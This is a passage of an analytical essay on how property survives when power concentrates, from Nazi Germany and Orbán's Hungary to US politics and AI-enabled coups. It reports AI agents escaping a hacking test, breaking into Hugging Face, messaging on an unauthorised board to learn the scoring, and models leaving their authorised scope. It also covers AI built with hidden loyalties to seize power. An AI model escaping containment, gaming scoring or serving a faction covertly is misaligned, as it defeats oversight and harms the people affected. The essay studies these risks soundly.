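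A big owner's security therefore came to depend on the regime's opinion of him. In 1933 the regime threatened the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers with a treason charge and forced him to surrender his patents and a majority of his company. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped to finance the Nazis, opposed the war in 1939 and fled, and the state confiscated his fortune. In 1937 Göring made the steel companies give up ore fields to a new state firm. When they prepared a joint protest, he telegraphed their leaders individually to warn that taking part would count as sabotage. The protest collapsed, even though the leaders were rich, well organised and knew each other.

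A law of September 1933 protected several hundred thousand medium-sized farms from creditors, but this protection was a conditional privilege. Only farmers who could prove "Aryan" descent qualified, they could not normally sell or mortgage the land, and a special court could remove any farmer it thought unfit.

Jews owned about 100,000 businesses when Hitler took office. Their formal title remained valid for more than five years, but boycotts, hostile officials and the loss of credit and public contracts forced many to sell cheaply. By the spring of 1938 only about 40,000 businesses were still Jewish-owned, although no general law had yet required Jewish owners to sell. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government fined the Jewish population a billion marks, collected the fine as a levy on their registered assets, and gave itself the power to force the sale of what remained. From November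 1941 the state automatically took the property of all German Jews living abroad, including those it had deported.

Political opponents lost the protection of the law within weeks, while Jewish owners lost it over several years. Non-Jewish competitors often bought the Jewish owners' businesses, much as the farmers in the game take a share of the merchants' money.

### Hungary before and after 2026

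Hungary's decline was much slower and far less violent. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010, used it to write a new constitution, and governed for 16 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026) describes how Fidesz enriched allied businessmen, largely through state contracts that the European Union financed. Lőrinc Mészáros, once a gas fitter in Orbán's home village, became the country's richest man.

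Ordinary Hungarians kept their homes, but some businesses suffered. In 2013 the government made tobacco sales a state monopoly and replaced tens of thousands of outlets with a few thousand licensed shops. Many of the licences went to people with links to Fidesz. A family grocer who lost his tobacco licence without compensation had to go to the European Court of Human Rights for a remedy, and won in 2015. Most shopkeepers did not take a case there.

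Elections were badly tilted, because Fidesz had redrawn the districts and its allies owned much of the press, but they still decided who governed. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won by a landslide and Orbán left office. Outside pressure helped, because the EU had begun withholding billions from Hungary in 2021, which left Orbán with less to share out. Such pressure has little place in the theory, although it also mattered in Bosnia.

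Magyar then had to take back privileges without creating new ones. In July his government set up an asset recovery authority that can both investigate and prosecute. Entrevue's *La Hongrie crée une autorité pour récupérer les milliards détournés sous Orban* reported that Magyar put the missing money at about 60 billion euros, and that the authority's head, Anna Unger, called Orbán's system "quasi-feudal" and expected no final verdicts in the major cases within her six-year term. Slow trials are a good sign for the rule of law, but they may disappoint voters. In August, Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026) reported that Mészáros had returned 150 million Czech crowns to the state, about 0.14 percent of his fortune of 107 billion.

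The case of Miklós Seszták, a former development minister, shows why observers disagree about the campaign. Parliament lifted his immunity, and a court ordered his detention on suspicion of taking bribes, which he denies. The authorities seized assets worth 9 billion forints, including his house and car dealership, and the prime minister announced the seizure on Facebook. Vesti.bg's *Унгария конфискува активи на бивш министър за 9 милиарда форинта* reports that Orbán calls the investigations an attempt to clear out political opponents and that Fidesz calls the arrested ministers political prisoners.

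If stolen assets were left alone, officials would learn that they can safely serve the next corrupt government, a danger implied by Naqvi and colleagues' argument. But the government is also reviewing all state contracts from recent years, and cancelling a lawful contract because the contractor backed Fidesz would be a new way of treating people according to their political ties. It would be reassuring if the authority also prosecuted people close to Tisza, and if courts sometimes ruled against the authority.

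### Market economies that closed

Mészáros grew rich through politics, but the historian Bas van Bavel thinks that over the long run the rich more often gain control of politics. In *The Invisible Hand?* (2016) he studies Iraq in the early Middle Ages, northern and central Italy from about the eleventh century, and later the Low Countries. All three developed active markets in land, labour and credit after ordinary people had won more freedom, often through revolts.

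In his account, growth at first benefited many people. But markets in land and capital let wealth accumulate, and as profits in trade fell, the rich bought land and government debt. They then used their money to gain office and changed the rules in their favour. In Florence, the richest 1 percent of households held about a quarter of the city's wealth by 1427, and a century later the Medici, a banking family, became its dukes. In the Dutch Republic, a small group of families came to control the town governments and held much of the public debt, while taxes on everyday goods paid the interest.

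North and colleagues could object that none of these places was an open access order, because they had no mass electorate or competing parties to oppose the rich. That seems a real difference, but van Bavel's cycles took several centuries, longer than any open access order has existed. Italy also suffered foreign invasions, so it is hard to say how much of its decline came from inequality.

### The United States since 2025

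The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) rates countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which includes fair elections, courts and limits on the government. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem says the drop in 2025 was about three times the next largest in the world.

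Some components fell more than others. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, and the score for the courts' ability to do so from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for civil rights and equality before the law, which bears most directly on property, fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.82 in 2025. The election scores held steady, partly because V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures describe the 2024 vote. V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*.

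The experts who assign these scores may share political views or react to the news. Pew Research Center compares V-Dem's rating with one from Freedom House, but Freedom House also relies on experts, so agreement between the two would be a weak check. Looking at what the government did to particular firms helps.

In the spring of 2025 President Trump signed orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents. Nine firms made deals with him, together promising almost $1 billion of free legal work. Four others sued, and federal judges ruled for all four, though the Justice Department appealed. In August he called on the chief executive of Intel, a chipmaker, to resign. About two weeks later the government took almost 10 percent of the company in return for money, most of which it had already promised as grants. The same month two other chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to give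 the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences.

Defenders of these deals say that governments have long bargained with big companies. The Obama administration took about 60 percent of General Motors in 2009, and the Biden administration negotiated its chip grants company by company. Defenders also say that taxpayers get something back for their subsidies and that Intel agreed to the terms. Critics reply that General Motors was bankrupt, and that Intel's agreement means less because the president had just demanded its chief executive's removal.

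The export deals seem the clearest move towards personal privilege, because no published law set a price that any exporter could pay. They resemble the special charters of the early nineteenth century. The law firms' victories are good evidence against such a move, since people the president disliked won in court under general rules. But the split between firms that settled and firms that fought fits Weingast's model uncomfortably well, because each settlement left the other firms more exposed, although the courts made it possible for a firm to resist successfully on its own.

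Tariffs are harder to judge. When the Supreme Court restricted the president's tariffs, he imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues say this in effect circumvented the court, but a government that accepted the ruling could have done the same. A uniform tariff is also more impersonal than a high one with exemptions for companies that please the president.

### Losing elections and losing property

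Weingast's argument suggests that a government can often threaten selected owners well before it dares to abolish elections. A cancelled election is easy to recognise and wrongs every opposition voter on the same day, while a refused licence or a hostile tax audit affects one owner and may be justified.

Free elections may also fail to protect an unpopular minority. In 1942 the United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Many had only days to sell their farms and shops for whatever they could get. Some white growers had lobbied for the removal and gained from it. Congressional elections went ahead that November, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. Congress paid limited compensation from 1948, and in 1988 it apologised and gave each survivor $20,000.

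Property can be fairly safe without free elections. Under British rule, Hong Kong's residents could not choose their government, yet owners trusted its courts. Final appeals went to judges in London, and the governor answered to ministers whom British voters could remove. Singapore ended appeals to London in 1994, and the same party has governed it since 1959. Its leaders have strong reasons to treat investors well, because much of the country's income depends on foreign companies that could move elsewhere. Shopkeepers and flat owners who cannot move depend on the government continuing to apply the same rules to them as to those companies.

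## Whether AI could let one faction rule without others

Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in 2024 after her army refused to shoot protesters. A ruler whose soldiers were machines might have stayed in power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can limit what a ruler does by refusing to cooperate. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could fight, administer and produce would remove that need. If a few people controlled such AI and it obeyed them, they could rule without anyone else's consent.

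The part of this argument about the past is fairly secure. The rest is partly a forecast, and the evidence for it is uneven.

### How dependence limits rulers

A ruler can ignore people he needs if they cannot organize a collective refusal, as Muhammad Ali did with his Egyptian conscripts. Some modern rulers have needed unusually few of their own people. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, lived from the 1990s on oil that foreign companies pumped, and used Moroccan guards. He was still president more than forty years later. Norway found oil in 1969, but it already had competitive elections and independent courts, and it kept them. Income that does not depend on citizens can let a ruler ignore them, but existing institutions may stop him.

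A plot to seize power is harder to carry out when it needs many people to cooperate. If a plan needs 100 people to follow unlawful orders, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6 percent (0.95 to the power of 100). If machines replaced all but ten of them, the chance would rise to 60 percent, and with three people it would be 86 percent. This calculation overstates how well large numbers protect a country, because real officers watch each other and sometimes all follow a coup they expect to succeed.

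Voters can also withhold consent, but AI might make their consent cheaper to obtain. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models elites that still need a majority for their policies but can pay to change opinions. A single elite that expects to change its mind later prefers an evenly divided public. If 80 percent of voters support a policy it wants to drop, it has to win over about 30 percent of the electorate, but if 52 percent support it, about 2 percent is enough. Cheaper persuasion moves opinion towards an even split faster. Two rival elites may instead try to build majorities too large for the other to overturn.

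### Machines that fight and administer

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. He need not be planning a coup when he does so. A head of state might insist for military reasons that the systems follow his orders, and their designers might never settle what should happen when an order is illegal.
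- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone who builds AI could make it secretly serve him, and governments and armies might then adopt it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons research or hacking.

All three arguments depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when they were written, and the first two also require armies and governments to rely on it. But a plotter might not have to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when other forces did not intervene.

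Machines would also differ from soldiers in how they disobey. Soldiers decide individually whether to follow an order, whereas robots running the same model would probably all respond alike. The whole force might refuse an unlawful order if its designers had trained the model to do so. Without that training, there would be no individual soldiers to refuse instead.

Armies are still a long way from fighting without people. In the war in Ukraine, small drones cause a large share of the casualties, and software can guide some of them through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones instead of infantry, but people operated the machines from a distance. Both sides still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the war in 2025, and Ukraine had lowered its minimum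 conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it needed more. Drones also need people to build, repair and transport them, and any of these people could refuse.

Civil administration seems no closer to doing without people. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a September 2026 US executive order that set up an AI chatbot on a government website to help people find federal services. Helping someone find the right service is much easier than auditing a company or evicting a family that refuses to leave.

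In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers what would follow if these limits disappeared. He argues that owners and workers have always needed each other, and that industrial countries built welfare states partly to avoid revolution. If machines could produce goods and supply military power, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and does not estimate its probability. He also treats self-interest as nearly the only reason for elites to support public schools, although many voters and politicians support them for other reasons.

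### Who controls the models, chips and electricity

Few companies train the most capable models. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Several Chinese developers are close behind, and an essay in War on the Rocks calls their models "near-frontier" and cheaper. Within each company, a few executives decide who may use a new model and when.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Carvalho reports that TSMC in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's advanced processors, Samsung made the rest, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. No single country contains the whole supply chain, so a faction that seized power in Washington or Beijing could lose its source of new chips. But the chips it already had would keep working for years, so a chipmaker's refusal to supply it would take effect far more slowly than a soldier's refusal to obey. Data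 centres also need huge amounts of electricity, which a grid operator could cut off, though a faction that controlled the police could presumably force the operator to restore it.

Carvalho explores a scenario in which AI companies absorb much of the economy, become part of the security state and gain the power to punish whole countries by refusing to serve them. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to suspend them for all its customers. At present, then, a faction that controlled the government could command an AI company more easily than the company could command the government.

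### Would the machines obey?

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and companies do not yet control their agents reliably. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all, within a few weeks, announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI, a research institute. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

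OpenAI has since claimed a large improvement with GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by the company's figures, the model went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of graded runs without the safety instructions OpenAI gives it in normal use, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. If the new rate held in practice, an army that gave such a system 100,000 tasks a day would still see about 70 violations a day, which it might accept in paperwork but probably not in weapons.

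Unreliable AI agents make rule by one faction harder for now, because a ruler who cannot trust them has a reason to keep human soldiers. But unreliable agents do not protect citizens the way a soldier with a conscience does. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and they were not refusing to harm anyone. Better obedience would prevent such accidents, but it would also make the agents more useful to a usurper. It therefore matters whether developers train a system to obey its operator in everything or only within the law.

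Carvalho predicted that nobody would deliberately halt AI development. OpenAI's decision shows that a company may withhold a finished model it cannot control, but withholding one release is a much smaller step than halting development.

### Companies that refuse military uses

An AI supplier can refuse to let its product be used for a particular purpose, much as a soldier can refuse an order, but the buyer can look for another supplier. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract end, and the department continued the project with other companies.

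Anthropic's dispute with the same department has been more serious. The company wanted to exclude two uses of its Claude models, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. The government technology news site Nextgov reported in June 2026 that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June ban on foreign users was also part of the feud. The government gave security as its reason and soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model too, which is some evidence against this.

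The dispute shows how weak a supplier's veto can be. If five suppliers each have an 80 percent chance of refusing an unlawful use and decide independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one accepts. The government needs only one supplier to agree, whereas a plot that needs 100 people fails if any of them refuses. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could corrupt all of an army's AI. This protects well against a disloyal company, but a disloyal president could give most of the work to the most compliant supplier.

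### Approved customers for the strongest models

The theory of limited access orders distinguishes advantages people hold on general terms from advantages they hold because of who they are. Early access to the strongest AI models for finding software flaws is a good test case, because a bank or security firm that has it can repair its systems before its competitors can.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on such models. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may ask the government whether a model crosses a classified threshold of hacking ability, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

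Three weeks later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted only a small set of government-approved partners to receive GPT-5.6 at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 organisations got the model, and OpenAI did not name them. The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives said they could not share how the White House approved customers. They sent it a list and received feedback.

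By the theory's test, this access was a privilege. A small security firm could not look up the conditions, prove that it met them and demand the model, just as the miller could not demand a charter for his bridge in 1790. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything and told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But a newsletter, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that a developer must take part to learn whether a classified threshold covers its model, and that the government's role in choosing partners makes taking part valuable.

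The privilege also ended too soon for anyone to build a lasting fortune on it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted launch, and the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models at about the same time.

The system behind it has lasted longer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration completed a framework for such models in early August but did not publish it, and that smaller developers complained. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place among the trusted partners as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

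OpenAI also selects its customers. It gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, and security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks already use it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO and the cyber agencies of the EU, France, Germany and Poland have access to its cyber models. It is reasonable to screen buyers of a dangerous tool, as governments do for explosives. An explosives licence can be impersonal if the law states who qualifies and refused applicants can appeal. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting of AI models, with decisions that expire and as much openness as is practical. A compulsory licence with published terms would be closer to a general rule than a voluntary arrangement with secret terms.

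### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controlling advanced AI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee both sets of reports. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

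The agreement is closest to an elite bargain, since it will last only as long as each party finds it worthwhile. It gives the signatories no exclusive right, so it is not a privilege like an early bank charter, and it binds nobody, so it is not a general rule. The signatories agreed to develop common standards, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. If the government later made those standards compulsory, the largest companies would have helped to write the rules for their smaller competitors.

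At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to see who keeps the promise, but a company that misses them still faces no penalty.

The accord deals mainly with accidents and misuse by outsiders. Its list of dangers does not include an AI system that serves a president or an executive against the law. Outside auditors could look for such loyalties, as Forethought recommends, but only if their contracts let them examine how the company trained the model.

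### What keeps force dispersed

Even a very capable AI company has no army, and a country that used AI to build one would face rivals with nuclear weapons and AI of their own. Capable models also spread. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, and thieves may spread other models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale of protection against theft. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses in access to American models push customers towards Chinese ones, so restrictions can help rivals too.

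These are good reasons to doubt that one faction could soon dominate the world, but weaker reasons to think that no faction could dominate its own country. Chinese missiles might deter an American dictator from attacking China, but they would not stop him from arresting judges. Foreign rivalry could even make a takeover at home easier, because a government that fears falling behind will hurry to automate its army. A downloaded model might give citizens useful advice, but it would not give them soldiers.

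Force within a country stays dispersed if different people control different parts of it. The United States has thousands of separate police forces, and state governors normally command the National Guard, though a president can take control of it. Forethought similarly proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such a rule would be much easier to adopt while generals, legislators and governors still have people who answer to them.

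In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and to keep advanced AI available to many parties, before that happens. Their forecast may be far too fast, but if it is roughly right, legislatures that meet for part of the year and courts that take years to decide a case would have trouble keeping up.

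## Whether property would survive one faction's overwhelming force

It is uncertain whether a small group could gain control of AI that can fight, govern and produce, and that obeys them. If one did, nobody else in the country could defeat the group, and it would need little from anyone outside it. There might be no violence, since people seldom start a fight they are sure to lose, but the group could still take their houses.

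### The bargain when fighting is cheap

In the earlier example, a fight permanently costs A and B 30 of their joint 100 a year, and 20 of that disappears because the loser's people and organisations stop producing. Suppose that A's machines can now do everything that B's people did. A fight then costs only 10 a year, and the winner keeps 90. (These numbers are only an illustration, and none of the writers discussed below uses them.)

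| A's chance of winning | Yearly cost of a fight | What A needs | What B can get in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| 95% | 30 | 66.5 | 3.5 to 33.5 |
| 95% | 10 | 85.5 | 4.5 to 14.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 0 to 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If A has a 95% chance of winning a fight, replacing B's people with machines cuts the most B can hope for from 33.5 to 14.5. B needs at least 4.5, which leaves a bargaining range of only 10. If A is certain to win and neither side loses anything by fighting, A can demand all 100. B has no reason to resist, because B would get nothing from a fight either. Peace can therefore last even if B loses its property.

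B's position is even worse if A could use B's land more productively. Suppose A's machines could get 20 more a year out of the land than B does. A could then fight, lose 10 and end up with 110, so no division of the present 100 would satisfy him. The two could still avoid a fight if B gave up the land for a payment of at most 10 a year, which would leave B at peace but dependent on A.

A much stronger faction might leave others more than it has to. Several writers have given reasons why it would respect their property, but each reason depends on something that may not be true of that faction.

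### Whether the faction would need anyone's output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies old arguments about kings and bandits to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He assumes that this AI cares nothing for human welfare and that nobody can punish it, but he still finds reasons for it to hold back. Those reasons come from the study of human rulers, so they ought to apply to a human faction as well.

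One reason is competition. If several superintelligences each dominate a territory, people can move their work to the one that takes least, so each has to moderate its demands. If a single superintelligence rules everyone, it still has a stake in what people will produce later, like Olson's settled bandit. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it can take in each later year from people who have lost the will to produce, and T what it could collect every year as a moderate tax. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers taxing to robbing if

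δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, robbing people is worth a total of 280 to the ruler, and taxing them is worth 600. The ruler would rob them only if its discount factor were below 0.5. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient.

Suppose the faction's machines do the work. Robbing the owners no longer reduces what the land and factories yield, so s is 100 too. Taking everything is then worth 1,000, while taxing is still worth 600. The left side of the condition is zero, so the faction would rob the owners however patient it was. Thompson concludes that full confiscation requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the ruler is impatient. That is true only if people produce something the ruler wants and could not get as easily without them. Leaving would not help much,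 because a rival faction with the same machines would have little reason to welcome newcomers, and a landowner cannot take his land with him.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. This argument applies to work that people have not yet done, and gives no protection to existing assets such as a farm, a copper mine or a block of shares. It also fails if the AI would rather ignore people than trade with them, and a faction with no use for people's work might still want the land they live on.

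People might have something to sell even if machines did every job better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in fees, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, if computer chips were scarce, AI might hire people for work that would otherwise use them.

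The argument depends on which resource is scarce, because people need energy to live but do not need AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that their case for safety through trade fails if human labour becomes worthless. Even if people's work kept some value, a faction might take their land and then hire them.

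### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, gives a reason property might survive that does not depend on anyone's labour. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly a trillion dollars. Together they could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. His example is Soviet Russia, where the state took over most land and industry after the 1917 revolution and industrial output fell by about 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for the whole collapse.

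Assadi is mainly concerned with AIs robbing humans, and he thinks the fear would restrain the AIs even if humans did no work and lived entirely off their property. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that the strong could rob only those who produced nothing. Assadi answered that today's useful AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete, so they would not want a rule that the useless lose their property. They might refuse to work for the AIs that robbed others, or demand higher pay.

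The fear of being robbed next deters seizures by people whom others could rob, or who need others to keep working and investing. A united faction with obedient machines is in neither position. Assadi accepts this for a single AI that could defeat everyone alone, because nobody would be left for it to alarm.

Members of the faction could still fear for their own property if each has a separate fortune. Suppose ten members could seize an outsider's estate worth 100 and split it equally, gaining 10 each. If the seizure raised each member's risk of losing his own fortune by 2 percentage points, a member worth 1,000 would expect to lose 20 and should object, while a member worth 200 would expect to lose 4 and should agree. The richest members would therefore have the most reason to defend outsiders' property.

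But if everyone understood that only outsiders were at risk, the 2 points would be zero. Assadi mentions Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry. Niemöller concluded that a regime does not stop at its first victims. Property in Nazi Germany gives Assadi less support, since most owners outside the persecuted groups kept what they had.

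### Rivals inside and outside the faction

Members who distrust one another may want deeds and courts for their own use, and might find it simpler to keep the existing ones than to invent new ones. Those courts could then go on serving everyone. This is probably the most realistic hope for ordinary owners, but the members could also close the courts to outsiders, as English royal courts once turned away unfree tenants. The hope also depends on the members being roughly equal. If one member can give the machines orders that the others cannot cancel, the others are in B's position too.

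A foreign power could restrain the faction, as costly fighting does. Suppose A is certain to beat B at no cost, but a neighbouring state would impose losses of 20 a year on A if he robbed B. A would then settle for 80, and B could keep up to 20. In Thompson's simplest model, the threat is believable only if the robbery hurts the punisher more than the punishment costs it. A foreign government loses little when a ruler robs his own subjects, so it is more likely to act for its own citizens who own property there.

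Even the threat of foreign retaliation may fail to protect property. In 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone, a French food company, and Carlsberg, a Danish brewer. Western governments had already frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine, so they had less left to threaten Russia with.

### Rules built into the machines

The AI itself might also refuse to help with a robbery. This possibility came up in the debate over *On owning galaxies*, a post that argues against the belief that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy their holders moons and galaxies. The post describes property rights as entries in government databases that have no effect unless someone with power enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. The head of a company who had an AI loyal only to him would not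 resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Several powerful AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but humans would not be parties to the agreement. Even a benevolent AI would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that AI may keep following its developers' published rules, as a good employee would, and that those rules would include obeying national law. He thought a chief executive who wanted to secretly replace the rules with his own wishes would have to find a new team of very able accomplices and keep everyone else quiet for months. If the rules held, money could stay valuable, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the economic system. One critic answered that the executive would have to buy off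 far fewer people than there are property owners. Another asked what would stop a whole company from turning its AI against everyone outside it.

Alexander's argument better explains why a faction might never gain control than what it would do afterwards, since a faction with overwhelming force has AI that obeys it. An AI that still insisted on obeying the law would obstruct a secret robbery, but a faction that controlled the legislature could pass a confiscation law, which the AI would then enforce. To prevent this, developers would have to build AI that protected owners even from new laws, and such an AI might also block taxes and land reforms that voters wanted. *Dos capital*, a response to a post favouring heavy wealth taxes, treats such taxes as the mild case of not respecting private property.

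A machine might work better as the guarantor of a particular bargain. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. When A was about to become much stronger, B would have kept the peace for a guaranteed 27.8 a year, and A would have gained by paying it. The only obstacle was that A could not reliably promise to pay. A treaty bot might make that promise reliable if A and B built it while B was still strong. However, A could hide a flaw in it that B might lack the skill to find.

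Such guarantors would matter even more over great distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which people settle other galaxies. Neighbours might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, so no central government could reliably punish it. The essay suggests sending superintelligent surveillance with the settlers instead.

### Wealth without power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hopes that AIs will tolerate human owners as American workers tolerate retired people. By his estimate, roughly a fifth of a six-figure income in the United States goes to support the old. Few workers would give that much voluntarily, but they pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. The analogy leaves out that retired people vote in large numbers and that workers expect to retire one day. Neither would be true of human owners and the AIs that supported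 them, unless Assadi is right that AIs will fear obsolescence.

A critic who replied to Patel's essay could think of few groups, if any, that kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and cited Europe's aristocracy as evidence. In 1800, landowners were the richest group in most of Europe and dominated politics, but industrialists overtook them within about a century. The critic also doubted that owners can protect themselves by buying a slice of the whole economy, because much new wealth comes from new firms whose shares outsiders cannot easily buy.

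Suppose that today's owners hold all the wealth and the economy then doubles 14 times. Each time, newcomers get a tenth of the new wealth, and everyone else shares the rest in proportion to what they already have. The original owners would end up with only 49 percent of the total, but they would be about 8,000 times richer. Owners can lose ground in this way and still keep their property, as English nobles kept their estates for generations after they could no longer raise armies. The danger is that as their share of the economy shrinks, owners have less and less influence over the rules that protect them.

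### Which owners would be most exposed

Members of the ruling group would have the best protection, because each could help block a decision against himself. The main threat to each would come from other members. Isabel dos Santos's Angolan fortune was safe only while her father was president.

Large owners outside the group would be less safe. Someone who owns a shipping line or half a city is worth robbing and might finance a rival. Muhammad Ali had the Mamluks killed but gave pensions to Egypt's harmless tax farmers, which suggests that rich people can fare worse if they also seem dangerous. Such owners can hold assets abroad, make themselves useful or buy a place in the group, but these measures work best before the faction is secure. Once machines do the fighting, owners can no longer hire an army unless someone is willing to sell them the machines.

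People with a pension or a few fund units have no power to coerce anyone, and one order to the few institutions that keep the records would be enough to take their savings without violence. In late 2010 Hungary's elected government told about three million members of private pension funds that they would earn no further state pension unless they moved their savings to the state. About 97 percent did so, and the government took over nearly 3 trillion forints. Few members had much choice, though they got state pension rights in return.

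Small savers have one advantage, because leaving them something might cost the faction very little. If the lands in the example came to yield 10,000 a year instead of 100, A could let B keep the 50 he had under an even split and give up only half a percent of the total. A faction with any goodwill might do that. B would have a comfortable income, but A could stop it at any time.

### Giving more parties a stake

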